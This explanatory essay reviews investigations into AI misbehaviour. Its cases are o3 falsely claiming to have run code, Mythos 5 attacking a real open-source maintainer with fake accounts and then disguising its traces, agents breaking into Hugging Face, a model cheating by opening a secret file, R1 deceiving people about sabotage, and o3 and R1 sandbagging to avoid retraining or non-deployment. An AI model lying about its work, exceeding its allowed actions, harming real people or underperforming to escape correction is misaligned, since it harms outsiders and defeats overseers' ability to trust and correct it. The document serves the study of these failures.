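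The research organization Transluce tested an early version of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025. This version had no tool for running code, so it could not have run any. It nevertheless said that it had, and in one conversation it claimed to have done so on a laptop outside the chat. When testers questioned such claims in the same session, the model defended them.

In *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025), Transluce suggested that discarded reasoning contributed to the model's false accounts. By the time a user asked how the model had got a number, OpenAI's software had deleted the reasoning that might have answered the question. Transluce also considered the effects of training. Rewarding correct answers does little to encourage a model to admit that it can't do something, and a model trained with a code tool may still describe using the tool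 when it isn't available.

The timing of a false claim helps distinguish these explanations. If the model says in its first reply that it ran code, dropped reasoning can't be the cause, because the software hasn't dropped anything yet. If the claim first appears in answer to a follow-up question, dropped reasoning could be the cause. Even then, it explains only why the model had to fill a gap, not why it filled the gap with a claim about a laptop when "I estimated it without a tool" would have worked equally well.

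Transluce found false claims about running code more often in OpenAI's reasoning models than in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which have no hidden reasoning that could be dropped. This fits the hypotheses about dropped reasoning and about training equally well, because the reasoning models had also had more of that kind of training. A better test would be to run the same conversations with the reasoning kept and with it dropped, and count the false claims in the follow-up answers. Outsiders couldn't do this with o3, but they could with newer models that let developers keep the reasoning.

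### Restarting Mythos 5 from a summary

Two investigations in 2026 had much better records. The first concerned a hacking exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AI agents had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left their internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 actions that agents took against real people and organizations, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

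When someone challenged the code in public, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless, so the traces it left online were a poor guide to what it had done. AISI staff reviewed the transcripts with automated scanning and expert reading, but still couldn't say for certain when the agent had understood that its actions were real. During the run, it had called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise.

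Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether that mistake explained the attack. They took the transcript up to the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code and ran it through the standard compaction process, which replaced it with a summary. They then added to the summary up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise and that the agent was on the real internet.

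The researchers started runs from each edited summary. In some, they let the model continue its task for up to 50 turns, while another AI system made up realistic results for its commands so that nothing reached the internet. In others, they asked the model directly about the maintainer and what the exercise allowed.

After about four additions, on average, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But with all 16 additions in place, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, where "continuing" included preparing a further harmful step. (If the true rate were below about 89%, 25 out of 25 would occur less than one time in 20.) When the summary also contained a section with an instruction not to attack, it still continued the attack in 3 of 25 runs.

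Both kinds of run started from the same text, so the difference between what the model said and what it did can't come from a difference in information. It could come from the question itself, because asking whether an attack would harm a real person introduces a subject that a model working on a task may never raise. In the tests by Järviniemi and colleagues, only 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack, depending on the model, contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

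Suppose someone questions an agent afterwards and it says, "Yes, I could see that it would hurt someone." The questioned copies of Mythos 5 show that a model in its position can work this out when asked, but not that the attacking copies had worked it out before they acted. The confession may be a correct judgement that the model first made when questioned.

In a separate evaluation with 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 raised the possibility in its reasoning that it was in a test of its alignment (whether it would act as its developers intend) in only 2% of samples. When someone later asked it an open question about the purpose of the exercise, it identified such a test in 45% of its answers. The model may sometimes have suspected this earlier without writing it down. But an investigator with only the later answers would have concluded that Mythos 5 often knew it was being tested, which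 its reasoning at the time gives almost no support for.

The answers also depended on the wording and timing of the question. Five other models, including Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, frequently attacked in situations where they said that attacking would harm a real person. When the question was just whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear mismatch between their answers and their actions. Järviniemi and colleagues also asked Mythos 5 directly about the maintainer after every turn of the 25 runs that had all 16 additions. As the task went on, it answered more often that the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence didn't support this.

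### What the restarts can show about the original run

Restarting from a summary is like rerunning the session from partway through. It shows how often the model attacks from that point and which information changes that rate. It can't recover the course of the original run, because the summary leaves out most of the earlier text and each restart involves new random draws.

The compaction process had carried words such as "persona" and "sim" into the original summary, which therefore presented real people as part of the simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues also replaced these words with neutral wording in every experiment, including those without further additions. The restarts therefore show that Mythos 5 would attack without the misleading words, but measuring how much those words contributed in July would require a comparison with runs that kept them.

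Replacing the internet with a simulation creates another problem, because a restarted model that suspects its surroundings are fake may be right, even though the July agent was wrong. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore left GPT-6 Astra out of these comparisons. In the separate 100-scenario evaluation, 89% of its runs included reasoning that the tool results were fabricated. This was much less common with the other models.

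Anthropic ran its own restarts. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) counts nine affected runs among the 43 with Mythos 5. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari) reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. So the attack was a likely result of putting Mythos 5 in that position.

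Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that editing the model's notes to warn of harm to real people lowered the 83% to 13% if the warning came before the attack began. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, and in 5% when researchers inserted explicit evidence that the developers were real.

This may be consistent with AISI's finding that 16 additions made no difference, because AISI's restarts began when Mythos 5 was already about to submit its malicious code, so the summary described an attack in progress. Anthropic uses the term "momentum" for this effect: after several steps, the model treats its approach as sound because of its own progress notes. If momentum explains the difference, the same warning can be decisive early in a run and nearly useless later, and a finding that a fact "made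 no difference" holds only for the point at which the researchers introduced it.

### Reasons that all point the same way

Järviniemi and colleagues also looked at how the models defended the claim that the maintainer was simulated. They listed 15 kinds of argument they considered clearly invalid and counted how often the models used each one when asked whether the maintainer was real. The percentages below are for Mythos 5.

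| Argument that the maintainer was simulated | Share of answers | Why it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The project contains a file of instructions for Claude | 90% | Human programmers who use Claude as an assistant have such files |
| The maintainer's profile mentions AI coding tools | 83% | Many real developers mention them |
| The exercise must have a reliable solution | 34% | It assumes that attacking the maintainer was the intended solution |
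| The date is 2026 | 12% | It was in fact 2026 |

All the invalid arguments that Järviniemi and colleagues found supported the conclusion that let Mythos 5 continue with its plan. Mythos 5 also used such arguments more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers conclude that Mythos 5 was probably engaged in a form of motivated reasoning, in which a conclusion's usefulness for finishing the task influences whether the model reaches it.

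The one-sidedness is weaker evidence of motivated reasoning than it looks. The maintainer was a real person, so a model could cite good evidence for that but had to rely on bad arguments to deny it. Even an unbiased but careless reasoner would produce more bad arguments for the false conclusion. A useful control would be a case in which the target was simulated and believing this interfered with the task. If Mythos 5 then produced bad arguments that the target was real, the case for motivated reasoning would be much stronger.

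The attacks continued even when the summary contradicted these arguments. If the belief that the maintainer was simulated had caused the attack, correcting it should have made attacks less frequent. In AISI's restarts, the corrections changed the model's answers but not its actions. "I thought they were simulated" would therefore not adequately explain these restarted runs, even where the model had written exactly that in its reasoning. It could still be a better explanation of why the original attack began, since Anthropic's early warnings did reduce the rate of attacks.

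Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that their two main sources, the reasoning and the answers, both come from the model under investigation, and that it is unclear how to verify them. They add that they couldn't have analysed the incident without the reasoning.

### Reading the record of the Hugging Face attack

In another incident in July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cyber evaluation broke into systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Ryan Greenblatt, Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk investigated for METR and Redwood Research, two research organizations that study risks from AI. Their *Brief independent investigation* (August 2026) relied on the same kind of record, the reasoning that the agents had written during the attack, rather than on asking the model about it later. The investigators judged that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's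 scorer worked.

A fresh instance could have read the transcripts and suggested a motive, but the agents wrote their reasoning at the time, before anyone asked them to explain the attack. Some of the records were inaccurate, though, so the investigators couldn't assume a statement in them was true just because an agent had made it at the time.

The agents, about 1,200 of them, had also exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, far too many for investigators to read without help from AI systems. METR and Redwood were cautious about what such AI analysts concluded. An AI analyst reading a transcript may supply a tidy motive that isn't in the record, or accept one that the agent put there.

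The second danger has already appeared in practice. Järviniemi and colleagues report that in an earlier incident involving Mythos 5, Anthropic's automated monitor, which reviews transcripts after the event, would probably not have raised an alarm, because the model's invalid reasoning made its actions look justified. Their own study also carries this risk, since they used Opus 5 to run the simulations and to classify all the models' responses, including Opus 5's own.

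An investigator can reduce the risk by asking an AI analyst for things that a person can check, such as every passage where the agent mentions a real person. Asking the analyst why the agent did it produces another explanation with the same problem as the first.

### Changing one feature and running it again

The main alternative to asking for a reason is to remove the suspected reason and see whether the behaviour changes. In 2026, researchers applied this method to what they call model incrimination. They imagine a company that catches its coding agent putting a bug into the software that monitors the agent. The company has to decide whether the agent did this on purpose or was confused, because the two call for different remedies. The researchers practised on milder misbehaviour in models whose motives they didn't know.

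In one task, Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, had to improve an email asking investors to fund a company in Myanmar. The company's files included a legal review showing that its main client used the product to surveil and target the population. The model added a warning to the email in 65% of runs, and in none when the researchers replaced the surveillance material with something harmless.

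The researchers read the model's reasoning and listed possible motives, then changed the files to remove one at a time. Removing the ethical concern lowered the rate from 65% to 35%. Removing either the legal risk or the risk to investors lowered it by only about ten points. The rate came close to zero only when they removed several motives together. So if the model had said it gave a warning to protect investors, that explanation would have been at best partly true.

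Changing one feature at a time can also miss a real cause. The researchers changed the company's location from Myanmar to Sweden under three conditions. The table shows how often the model added a warning in each.

| What else the researchers had removed | Company in Myanmar | Company in Sweden | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% | 59% | 6 points |
| Several other motives | 18% | 13% | 5 points |
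| The same motives, and signs that the email misrepresented the company | 19% | 3% | 16 points |

The country seems hardly to matter in the first row, but it accounts for most of the remaining warnings in the last. The researchers' explanation is that the misrepresentation gave the model another reason to warn investors, so the country became important only when the misrepresentation was removed. The same could be true of the deleted file. If the name "settings_old" and the ten-file limit were each enough to make the assistant delete it, a programmer who removed them one at a time and reran the task would see the file deleted each time, and might wrongly conclude that neither was a cause.

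Reruns also average over runs that may have gone very differently. In another task, Kimi K2 Thinking could cheat by opening a file that contained a secret number. The runs split into two groups within the first few paragraphs of reasoning, before the model had taken any action. The model cheated about 80% of the time in the group where it spent more of those paragraphs reasoning about the set-up, and hardly ever in the other. Rerunning the task from scratch mixes the two groups. To explain one run, an investigator would do better to restart from that run's opening paragraphs, which requires having saved them.

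In the same task, the researchers continued the session and asked the model whether opening the file had been legitimate. It said yes 80% of the time. When they instead gave it the whole session as an outside document and asked about it in the third person, it never said yes. They were asking whether the action was acceptable, so the result doesn't show which approach would better identify its cause. But the size of the difference suggests that the model's verdict depends heavily on whether it appears as the actor or as a reader. The difference is larger than most of the own-turn effects in controlled experiments.

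Telling a fresh instance what an earlier one did can change how it behaves. In a task about a sabotaged evaluation, DeepSeek R1 deceived people about the sabotage 46.9% of the time when a message said that a previous instance of the model was responsible, and 7.4% of the time when the saboteur was a developer acting as a whistleblower. R1 was the only model to show such a strong effect. The message included the line "I hope you understand why I did this", and the effect was much weaker without that appeal. A programmer who tells a fresh instance "you deleted this file yesterday" may therefore get a more favourable account of the deletion than one who says "an assistant deleted this file".

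A model's stated reasons can at least suggest what to change in a follow-up test. In AISI's 100 scenarios, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 gave up on attacks mainly because of practical obstacles, such as failing to create an account, while Opus 5 and several others mainly said that the attack was harmful or outside the task. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that the first three models would attack more often if it were easier. Rerunning the scenarios without those obstacles would test both this suspicion and the stated reasons.

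### The dispute over o3's failed arithmetic tests

Changing one feature works only if people agree on what the change removed. The model incrimination researchers ran into this problem with an arithmetic test on which o3 and DeepSeek R1 sometimes gave wrong answers on purpose, known as sandbagging. The models found instructions that said a model scoring above 50% would not be deployed and that developers would remove its knowledge of arithmetic.

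A model might sandbag because it wants to avoid these consequences. It might also be confused about what the user wants. The user began by saying they wanted to see whether the model could be deployed, and according to the instructions, a high score would prevent deployment, so a helpful model might conclude that it should score low.

The researchers designed two changes to remove the confusion but keep the consequences. In one, they moved the threshold into a change log and noted that developers had removed it from the instructions so that models wouldn't see it, although the policy still applied. In the other, they removed the opening sentence about deployment, lengthened the instructions and marked the threshold as information for developers. Either change stopped R1 from sandbagging. The researchers then tried both changes unaltered on o3, and it stopped too. They concluded that confusion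 fully explained the behaviour of both models.

A researcher who had worked on *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), an earlier study of o3 in a similar test, objected. That study varied what would happen to a model that scored well. o3 sandbagged when a high score meant losing knowledge or not being deployed, but not when it led to unrelated consequences included as controls. If o3 had merely taken the threshold for an instruction to do badly, it should have done badly whatever the consequence.

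The incrimination researchers replied that only the consequences about deployment clashed with the opening sentence, so confusion could still explain the pattern. The critic then reported results from prompts without that sentence, with 200 runs per variation. o3 still sandbagged in many runs when the consequence was deployment or the loss of knowledge, but not in the controls. The incrimination researchers accepted that this answered their objection. They had already withdrawn their strongest wording about o3, partly because they couldn't see its full reasoning, but they stood by their conclusion about R1.

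The critic and the researchers continued to disagree about what it means when a change makes misbehaviour disappear. The critic argued that this proves little, because some combination of extra instructions will almost always have that effect, even on a model that really is trying to avoid the consequences. The researchers answered that they hadn't searched for a combination that worked on o3. They had aimed at one specific confusion, developed the changes on R1 and applied them to o3 once. That is a good defence against the charge of searching, but the changes may also have affected something other than confusion. To measure how often such methods reach the right verdict, the critic suggested contests in which one team would set up a case and another would investigate it.

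The critic also mentioned that when o3 graded its own transcripts from the test, it concluded that nobody would believe it had simply been confused. The incrimination researchers doubted that this revealed much about the o3 that had taken the test. They argued that if o3 were given a different model's transcript and told that the transcript was its own, it might well find strategic deception there too. That finding would have nothing to do with how o3 had behaved.

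The grader has the same weights as the model that took the test, and a model's own explanations seem to help slightly more than an outsider's in predicting its behaviour. The grader may therefore be better than another reader at judging how o3 tends to interpret such instructions. However, the critic didn't rely on this. The self-grading result was a side note in the earlier study, and the argument rested on the rates in the reruns.

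The objection seems right about what the grader's verdict means. The grader read a transcript, and "nobody would believe it was confused" predicts what other readers would think. That prediction could be correct even if o3 had been confused. The grader would need privileged access to the run to report firsthand whether o3 was confused.

The researchers' thought experiment could be run as a real one by giving o3 a mixture of its own transcripts and another model's, labeling half of each kind as o3's and half as the other model's, and asking whether the model in each transcript was confused. If the verdicts changed with the labels, o3 would be responding to what it was told about authorship. If they depended only on the contents, and another capable model gave the same verdicts, o3 would be reading the transcripts as any outsider could. Its verdicts would deserve special weight only if it judged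 its own transcripts more accurately than that model did, and checking this would again require cases in which someone already knew why the model had failed the test.
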